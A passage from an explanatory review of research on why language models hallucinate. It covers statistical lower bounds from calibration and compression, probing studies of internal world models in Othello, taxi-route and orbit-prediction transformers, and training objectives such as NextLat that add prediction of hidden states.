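The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of examples, N. In the example with 100 million birthdays, of which 20 million appear once, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate here would be at most about 0.20, close to that minimum. The earlier formula would have been useless for birthdays because, with one true date for every 364 false ones, its third term alone would be 0.82 at the same level of confidence.

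Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not remove the lower bound on errors (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revised version in *Nature*, 2026). A model that matches the text will say "I don't know" about as often as the writers do, but the writers say it where their own knowledge has gaps, and the model's gaps are different.

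### Does it matter that the model predicts the next word?

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis "does not rely on properties of next-word prediction" or on the transformer architecture. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training a model to predict each token minimises the same loss as training it to predict whole documents. People also speak one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala allow that a transformer might begin a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully, but attribute this to limits on computation, not to the statistics of the objective.

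Yet the *Nature* version attributes statistical pressure towards hallucination to "next-word pretraining", using the same inequality. The two statements are compatible because cross-entropy contributes to the result but splitting the text into tokens does not. Suppose someone multiplied the probabilities of all the statements that a model accepts by a factor s, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the share of the model's output that it accepts minus the share of real text that it accepts. The absolute value of this slope is the calibration gap. Unless the gap is zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training tends to close the gap.

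This only partly supports the objective account. Fitting a probability distribution to only true statements still leads to false ones, but the same argument would apply if the statements were not text.

### What a model trained on states would still have to guess

The derivation does not require the training items to be sentences. Each item could be a complete record of a latent state, such as a kitchen and everything in it, and a model could learn by cross-entropy to assign probabilities to such records. The model will tend towards calibration for the same reason, and the same lower bound on error applies to facts that the training records omit and no rule implies. It might predict perfectly that a dropped glass will break and still have to guess whether a closed cupboard holds six glasses or eight. A different loss may not help. If six and eight are equally likely, a model that minimises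 squared error will predict seven, which is always wrong.

Such a model could still hallucinate less than a language model, for reasons unrelated to its objective. Its training data might cover facts better. A simulator's log could list the glasses at every time step, so a fact that appears once in text would appear thousands of times in the log. The model might also report its probabilities instead of picking a number, which is a form of abstention.

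Learning rules helps much more with facts that follow from them. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 < 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. The same applies to the broken glass, if the model has learned the environment dynamics.

Models still make mistakes about derivable facts, and the comparison with judging covers some of them. A trigram model, an old type of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only "out of". If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not reduce this error, but using the whole sentence as context would.

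Counting letters is a less clear-cut case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length, spells out the word and counts correctly. Both models work with text, so R1's success shows that a model doesn't need to be trained to predict states of the world to get right a fact it can work out. Such training might still help a network learn the rules of a physical environment. The bounds don't settle that question, and this is where the training objective could most plausibly explain hallucination.

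### Facts that the model has seen and lost

Missing data cannot explain every false claim about an arbitrary fact. Authors publicise their books and articles, so references tend to appear many times in training text and the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models invent them because they lack the capacity to store all the real ones.

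Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that when facts follow no pattern and memory is limited, a language model's best strategy is to give some false statements high confidence rather than forget facts or abstain. The proof assumes that the model has seen every fact and that the training data are perfect. They compare the model to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set and sometimes accepts an item that does not belong. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) also treats compression as a source of error separate from missing coverage, and combines the two in a single bound.

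Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a simple formula for the idealised case in which true statements are very rare. If the model's confidence scores carry at most R nats of information per fact (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the model accepts every true statement, it must also accept at least a fraction e⁻ᴿ of the false ones. This minimum halves with each extra bit, and at seven bits per fact it is one in 128. Applied roughly to birthdays, that means the model accepts nearly three wrong dates for each person.

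Xu and colleagues then add rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that has learned the rule for grandmothers can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother, but it still has to memorise the two facts about parents. Xu and colleagues split the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts, which are the rules, the arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples the data happened to include. When the total is fixed, the more of it the rules take up, the less is left for arbitrary facts. In their experiments with small transformers, adding rules led to more false claims about arbitrary facts, and the effect was smaller in larger models.

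A network that devotes more of its capacity to dynamics might get better at predicting what happens to a falling glass but worse at recalling people's birthdays. That would weaken the claim that models hallucinate because they are trained to predict text rather than to model the world. This tradeoff is only a possibility, because Xu and colleagues' bounds do not determine how training divides a network's capacity, and a large model may have enough for both.

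### Giving up calibration

The bounds subtract miscalibration in full, so they may set no minimum error rate for a badly calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because it seldom produces the statements that people write. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training.

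The *Nature* version goes further, arguing that models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated" once developers have aligned them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) seems to take the opposite position, treating hallucination as a form of miscalibration and calling for calibration to become a main target of training. Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "calibrated". A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday is poorly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because people who write about a birthday usually give the date. The same model is doing well in the usual sense, which is that confidence should match how often the model is right.

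Miscalibration alone is not enough to prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but drop calibration. A model innovates, in their sense, if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Since all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. The converse holds with high probability. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. Every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so the chance that any particular one is true is at most K/|U|. A model that innovates therefore gives some probability to a falsehood with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

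Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K/(δ|U|))

where g(U) is the share of the model's output that is new. If there are at most a million true statements and a billion unseen ones, then with 99% confidence at least 90% of the new statements are false. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula. Kalai and Vempala had needed the assumption about equal expected frequencies to remove it, and without that assumption their bound would be useless here beyond about a thousand documents. Das and Srivastava pay for the weaker assumption when they express their result in terms of the missing mass, which they have to divide by K + 1. If there can be up to a million facts and the missing mass is 20%, the floor under the hallucination rate is then no higher than about one in five million, although the rate itself may be far above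 it.

Das and Srivastava conclude that, within this framework, only a model that never innovates can avoid hallucination entirely. The framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data could have produced it, and it treats all unseen statements as equally plausible. The second assumption doesn't hold when a model correctly works out a new sum, because the right answer is more plausible than the others even though the model hasn't seen it. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on whether outputs are true may reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps innovating. A model can also abstain without innovating if "I don't know" appears in the training data.

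### One wrong dissertation

This theory is difficult to apply to a particular mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, with the years 2005 and 2007. The correct title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and the dissertation is from 2001.

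The title may have been missing from the training data, or the models may have seen it and failed to retain it. They may also have answered despite some sign of uncertainty, since most tests reward guessing. A lower bound cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it describes an average over many facts and puts no upper limit on errors from other causes. All three chatbots were also trained further after pretraining, which can create a large calibration gap. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Subtracting such a gap could reduce the lower bound to zero.

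Even for base models, real training text differs from the idealised text the theory assumes. Falsehoods in real text would probably raise the error rate, but Kalai and Vempala concede that other features, such as several facts in one document, might lower it. To find out why ChatGPT got the dissertation wrong, a researcher would have to search its training data for the title, look for traces of the title inside the network, or retrain the model with more copies and ask again.

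## Measurements of what text-trained models represent

To look inside a network for traces of the dissertation's title, researchers would start with its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from its input and passes to the next layer. If the model is open, they can record the activations and test them for information that never reaches the output.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

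p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. To test whether a model tracks the glass in a story, a researcher would run it on thousands of stories, label each glass as broken or intact, fit W to most of the labels and check the probe on the rest. The model itself doesn't change. A high score means that the activations contain the information in an accessible form. But the model may make no use of it, or the probe may have picked up on something else, such as the word "shards" earlier in the story.

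An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher alters the activations as the model runs, so that the probe's output changes from "broken" to "intact", and looks at what the model writes next. If a character now drinks from the glass, the altered activations helped determine the text.

### Othello boards

In the board game Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The model received only the names of the squares, without the board or the rules. After training, its top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the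 training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer had an error rate of 1.7%, against about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

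The linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. A probe can therefore score poorly even when the model has the information, if the researcher chose the wrong labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

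Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. This suggests that the model uses shortcuts as well as the board to choose its moves.

A model with a good internal board can still give probability to illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the same model gives to illegal moves, which rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Since the model's top choice is almost always legal, greedy decoding would avoid nearly all of these errors, while sampling would produce some of them. This clearly illustrates the decoding account, at least for a board game.

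Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes on the activations could accurately separate illegal moves from legal ones. A second detector, which needed no labels, used only how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. It reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning that it scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers did not test whether the model uses any of this information.

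### Belief states

An Othello transcript determines the board, but most text leaves the state that produced it uncertain. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied the uncertain case with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit a token at each step. Their simplest example emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit, in an endless cycle.

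An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The probability that a random bit comes next is

P(random bit next | 1) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

If the second token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, and the next token is certain to be 0.

After "01", the observer knows that a random bit comes next, whereas before the first token the observer knows nothing. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that kept only what it needs to predict the next token could treat them alike. But the observer's belief states differ between the two cases, and so do the predictions for later tokens.

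Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on harder processes. One process repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model had therefore learned to represent more than it needed to predict the next token. Only a probe that read all the layers together found the full structure, because the last layer had lost much of it.

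Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training need not produce such compact summaries, because a transformer can always look back at earlier tokens.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six open language models, the largest with nine billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without further training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 processes. Replacing the represented belief with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, so the models were using the represented belief to predict.

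For most combinations of model and process, a readout trained on intermediate activations predicted the next letter more accurately than the model's own output did. Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were typically about as good as those of a simple predictor that uses only the last four or so letters. But Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well, so these results don't show how often language models form good belief states.

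Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process in the toy experiments dictates the entire language, and proposes planting a known variable in more natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which searches for belief states in a pretrained model, warns of false positives. A group of features can form the expected shape merely because each covers a different range of some shared variable. Linear probes can also miss structure. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that models' representations of probability distributions can be strongly curved, so a single straight direction often describes them poorly.

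### The map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed after the distances were slightly altered, and a third from random walks.

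All three models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top choices were legal turns, and a linear probe found the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The first model's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that producing legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

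Vafa and colleagues' own test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept it after both. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much more accurate.

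The researchers also tested the models on detours, replacing the model's chosen turn at random points with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust, but with 75% of turns replaced it produced a valid route only about half the time.

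For two years this was among the best evidence that accurate prediction can hide an incoherent world model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the random-walk model's activations and found that its map was largely correct. They represented each intersection by the average activations of rides passing through it, which identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also replaced the representation of one intersection with that of another. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the right move for the new location in most trials.

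The model made errors when it no longer represented its current location accurately. It stores thousands of intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Far from the destination on a long ride, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. Such rides are rare in the training data, where trips begin nine moves from the destination, compared with a median of 32 in the test that produced the strange map.

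When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for coherent continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the coherence test, including the 94 that failed, the activations placed both routes at the correct intersection.

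An illegal turn is a false claim about the street map, and the model made such claims despite having a good map. Only about 6% of them were due to unlucky sampling, where the model had given all illegal turns together a probability below 0.1%. In most cases, the model failed to apply its map in situations that the training data rarely covered.

The other two models lacked a good map. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, which was trained on altered shortest routes. This second model has the same architecture and next-token objective as the random-walk model, for which the figure was 99.6%, so the difference must come mainly from the data. The random walks were more varied and about three times as numerous. This supports the coverage account, but it also confirms that the objective did not guarantee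 a coherent map.

The original probe had found the current intersection in 92% of cases for the model that now scored 17.1%. The first figure is a share of cases and the second is a share of intersections that pass a threshold, so a probing score is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what it measures.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also have an accurate picture of the world that is useless for a new question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a small dataset, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this is

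F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The predicted forces were inaccurate. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five sets of solar systems. One of these laws, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), did not involve distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

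Vafa and colleagues chose this test to avoid the problems of probing. Activations can contain several descriptions of a state, and a probe cannot show which of them the model uses when it learns something new. They found a similar pattern in Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the board it drew still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Next-token training had preserved the information needed to predict a move but lost some of the other information about the board.

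Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were fed to the model. The original study had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added some noise to the past positions, and trained the model to minimise squared error.

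The result depended on how many past positions the model received. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well. The first model's representation resembles Kepler's account of orbits, which described their shape, and the second's resembles Newton's, which explained them by force. Both models were trained to predict the next position with the same loss, so the objective did not determine which representation they learned.

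The Kepler-like model also predicted orbits more accurately. A researcher who probed it only for force might have concluded that it had no good world model, when it had one based on ellipses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. They used simpler orbits than the original study, so their results don't prove that the model in that study had also learned ellipses.

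A language model may not represent a distinction that rarely mattered for predicting its training text. Similarly, knowing a planet's elliptical orbit is enough to predict where it goes next, but not to answer every question about gravity.

### Signals that an answer is wrong

The evidence from large language models concerns truth more directly. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They tested four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film roles. All answers came from greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

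The probes worked best on the tokens in the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares the probes' AUC with that of two simpler methods on three datasets. The first method uses the lowest score that the model gave to any token in the answer, and the second uses the model's reply to a prompt about whether its answer is true. The Winobias dataset tests whether a model can identify which person a pronoun refers to.

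| Model and method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, lowest token score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, asking the model | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, lowest token score | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, asking the model | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, probe | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

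The models' activations therefore contain information about errors that does not appear in their output. Some of this information is present before the answer begins. A probe applied at the end of a trivia question reached an AUC of about 0.76, so it was partly detecting whether the model could answer that kind of question. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) similarly distinguishes signals that depend on the question from signals that come from the answer alone.

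Recognizing that an answer is wrong takes much less information than knowing the right one. A model asked for someone's birthday that gives every date about the same probability may carry a strong signal that "3 July" is a guess and still have no information about the real date. A model with that signal has the information it needs to decline to answer.

In other cases, too, the model seems to represent the right answer. Orgad and colleagues found questions for which the activations distinguished the correct answer from incorrect ones, yet the model consistently gave an incorrect one. Ignorance cannot fully explain such errors. The objective account predicts them for popular misconceptions, but the experiment doesn't show that imitation caused them. The errors also count against Liu and colleagues' view that hallucination is inaccurate internal world modelling, unless "world modelling" includes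 every step between the representation and the output.

These probes do not detect truth in general. A probe trained on one task worked on others that required similar skills, such as recalling facts, but on tasks that required other skills it did no better than the model's own token scores. It may have learned signs of difficulty specific to a task, such as an obscure name in a trivia question. The probe also has an advantage over the model because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers to pick out the differences in activations that go with errors, while pretraining gives the model no such labels.

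### Recognising a name

Interventions give better evidence that models use signals of this kind. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) identified features in a model's activations that track whether it recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made a chat model refuse questions about people it recognised. Strengthening the one for known names made it invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. These features came from the base model, before any chat training, but still controlled refusals in the chat model. Predicting text was apparently enough to create the signal, and later training connected it to refusals.

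GPT-4 became less well calibrated during reinforcement learning, which also suggests that pretraining on text can produce useful information about uncertainty. Later training may use or obscure that information.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how a model can answer a question even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features promotes declining to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress that group. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

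## Experiments that add the prediction of states to training

Several groups have trained language models with a different objective to see how the models turn out, because measurements inside a finished model cannot show this. Most keep the next-token loss and add a loss for predicting a "state", which ranges, depending on the study, from the network's own activations to the text of a web page.

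### Predicting the next hidden state

In Next-Latent Prediction, or NextLat, Teoh and colleagues train a transformer to make its own activations predictable. At each position t, the last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, hₜ, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. Training then works as follows:

1. The transformer reads a text and produces a hidden state at every position. The usual cross-entropy loss scores its token predictions.
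2. A small second network takes hₜ and the token that actually came next, and predicts the following hidden state, hₜ₊₁.
3. A second loss measures the distance between this prediction and the real hₜ₊₁.
4. A third loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the token probabilities that follow from the predicted hidden state with those that follow from the real one.

The training software minimises a weighted sum of the three:

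L = L_token + λ₁ · L_state + λ₂ · L_KL

A network could make its hidden states easy to predict by making them all alike. The token loss works against this. Training also treats the real hₜ₊₁ as a fixed target, so it cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. After training, the transformer can generate text without the second network.

Suppose every text in a toy language consists of the word "broken" or "intact", then two commas, then the first word again. A transformer can have the same hidden state after the first comma in both kinds of text and still predict perfectly, because the next token is always a comma and the model can look back at the first word when it needs to repeat it. NextLat penalises this shortcut. The hidden state after the second comma has to distinguish the two words, since one of them comes next. The second network must predict that state from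 the previous state and a comma, so the previous state has to distinguish them too.

Teoh and colleagues prove the general version. Their theorem has two conditions:

- hₜ gives the correct probabilities for the next token.
- hₜ and the next token together give the correct hₜ₊₁.

If both conditions hold at every position, hₜ is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the text, where the last hidden state is enough to predict the last token. If hₜ₊₁ is enough to predict everything after it, then so is hₜ, because hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token (the first condition) and, combined with that token, gives hₜ₊₁ (the second). Ordinary training optimizes only for the first condition, and Hu and colleagues, whose work Teoh and colleagues build on, had proved that this condition alone does not guarantee a belief state.

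Hu and colleagues' own remedy was the Belief State Transformer. One transformer reads the beginning of a text forwards and another reads the end backwards. Together they predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end, for many choices of beginning and end. This also produces belief states, but training is slow. In a speed test by Teoh and colleagues, the Belief State Transformer completed 0.89 training steps a second, compared with 3.09 for both ordinary training and the simplest form of NextLat.

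Even an ideal belief state would not contain a birthday that nobody has written down. The state loss compares predictions with the network's own activations rather than with the world, so a model that wrongly represents a glass as intact can achieve a low loss by predicting that it will keep representing the glass as intact. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation, but in the largest experiment the state loss rose near the end of training, and the researchers could not explain why.

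### Taxi rides, sums and web text

Teoh and colleagues tested NextLat on the Manhattan taxi rides, where Vafa and colleagues had found that models predicted next turns almost perfectly but had an incoherent map. Teoh's team trained transformers on the same random walks with different objectives, including multi-token prediction, in which extra layers learn to predict tokens further ahead, in this case eight beyond the next one.

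| Objective | Valid routes | Coherence (true map = 1) | Valid routes with 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

This experiment measures false claims, because an invalid route is a false claim about the streets. NextLat reduced invalid routes from 3.0% of routes to 1.3% with the same data and the same transformer, which is direct evidence for the objective account. Its hidden states also used about 53 effective dimensions instead of 160, which suggests a more compact map.

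But multi-token prediction, which adds losses only on tokens, achieved much of the same improvement. The ordinary model also had a far higher coherence score than its counterpart in the original study, which scored 0.50. Teoh and colleagues used a deeper network, trained it for six passes through the data instead of one, and tested it on shorter trips. With these changes and the same objective, the coherence score rose more than it did when NextLat replaced ordinary training.

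Another count of false claims comes from Countdown, a puzzle game in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. Given 14, 83, 88 and 91 and the target 23, it could write 83 − 14 = 69, 91 − 88 = 3 and 69/3 = 23. After training on the same 500,000 problems, the ordinary model solved 33.1% of the test problems, the Belief State Transformer 42.3%, and NextLat 54.8% when it predicted one hidden state ahead. With predictions eight steps ahead, NextLat solved 58.7% and multi-token prediction 57.3%. The loss based on the distance between hidden states mattered most. NextLat solved 50.7% with that loss alone and 38.2% with the Kullback–Leibler loss alone.

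Most calculation errors came in the last equation. A model that had chosen its first two steps badly could no longer reach the target, so it wrote a false equation that ended in the right number. One-step NextLat's final equations were true 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the next best model. Teoh and colleagues attribute the difference to better planning. But every training example ended in a solution, so the models had no examples of giving up. A way to abstain might have removed many of the false equations without any improvement in planning.

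A simpler planning task shows why next-token training can fail even when the data contain the answer. The model receives a graph with several arms that meet at a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. During training, it receives the correct path so far when it predicts each node. After the first step, it only has to look up the next edge, so it can learn to do that without ever learning to choose the right arm. NextLat solved close to 100% of the graphs in all three sizes tested, while the Belief State Transformer began to fail on the largest.

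Another test involved keeping track of five objects through a series of rearrangements. After training on sequences of 12 tokens, the second network was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36. The transformer trained alongside it failed on the longer sequences, as did one trained in the ordinary way. A chatbot that used only the transformer would therefore gain nothing from what the second network had learned.

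The gains nearly disappear for ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy across eight standard benchmarks was 58.82% for the ordinary model, 58.79% for one-step NextLat and 59.21% for two-step NextLat. Both versions of NextLat were slightly worse at predicting held-out web text, with perplexities (the exponential of the average loss) of 10.83 and 10.88, compared with 10.52 for the ordinary model. On simple children's stories, however, NextLat's hidden states contained more information about words up to 20 tokens ahead. Most of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so they don't measure how often a model makes false claims when it writes its own answers. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models may show larger gains.

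The contrast with the taxi rides makes sense because Manhattan has a few thousand intersections and fixed rules, and the taxi's position matters for every turn. Web text depends on countless states, most of which affect few words.

### Multi-token prediction and LLM-JEPA

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, argue that multi-token prediction pushes a network towards belief states, but they also report a fault that they call "structural hallucinations". Because the loss scores only tokens, training can encourage the network to take shortcuts between internal states, including ones that the environment's rules forbid, as if a taxi could jump across a block. Their method ties the predictions to the sequence of hidden states as well as to the tokens. On artificial graphs and the Manhattan rides, this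 reduced the forbidden shortcuts and made the models more robust to disturbances.

These structural hallucinations are faults in the network's internal states and may not lead to false claims in the output. In the experiment by Teoh and colleagues, plain multi-token prediction produced fewer invalid routes than ordinary training. The two results are compatible if some shortcuts never affect the turn the model outputs.

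LLM-JEPA, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), applies LeCun's idea of predicting representations to language models. As Teoh and colleagues describe it, training brings the representations of paired text and code closer together, such as those of a sentence and a program that express the same request. The method needs pairs assembled by hand, so it doesn't extend to ordinary text. It also teaches a model which expressions belong together rather than how an action changes a state, so it tests LeCun's preference for abstract representations better than it tests the claim about environment dynamics.

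### Agents that predict the results of their actions

A language agent acts by writing commands, such as a click on a web page, and receives the result as text. Researchers can therefore train it to predict what an action will do, using the actual result as the right answer. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with recordings of experts completing tasks. At each step, they had the model propose other actions, carried them out and saved the results. On a flight-booking site, for example, entering an invalid date might lead to an error message. They first trained the model to predict the results of both its own actions and the experts', and then trained it to imitate the experts.

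For comparison, the same models were trained only to imitate the experts, for the same number of steps. Across three models and eight benchmarks, the models that had also been trained to predict results did better in all 24 comparisons. The largest gain was on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a three-billion-parameter model went from completing 41.8% of tasks to 60.2%. The smallest was 0.9 points, on questions that require a search engine. In unfamiliar versions of ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 63.3% to 78.1%. These are mostly rates of completed tasks, which provide little evidence about hallucination.

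The training loss for predicting a result s′ from the current page s and an action a is

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

All three are text, so the loss is the ordinary next-token loss. As in pretraining, the model learns about the environment by predicting tokens, but these tokens describe what followed its own action.

That suggests the gains came from better data, and other results support this. When Zhang and colleagues saved the results of more alternative actions at each step, performance rose steadily. They also had the model write explanations of the experts' choices without seeing where the alternatives led. Training on these explanations lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%, possibly because they contained invented facts. Explanations based on the real results instead raised it to 58.2%, about as much as predicting the results did, so the model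 could evidently learn from the same observations in more than one way.

However, Zhang and colleagues both added new pages and began training the model to predict pages, so their main comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The experts' recordings already included the page that followed each action, but imitation does not train the model to predict those pages.

### Changing the loss on the same experience

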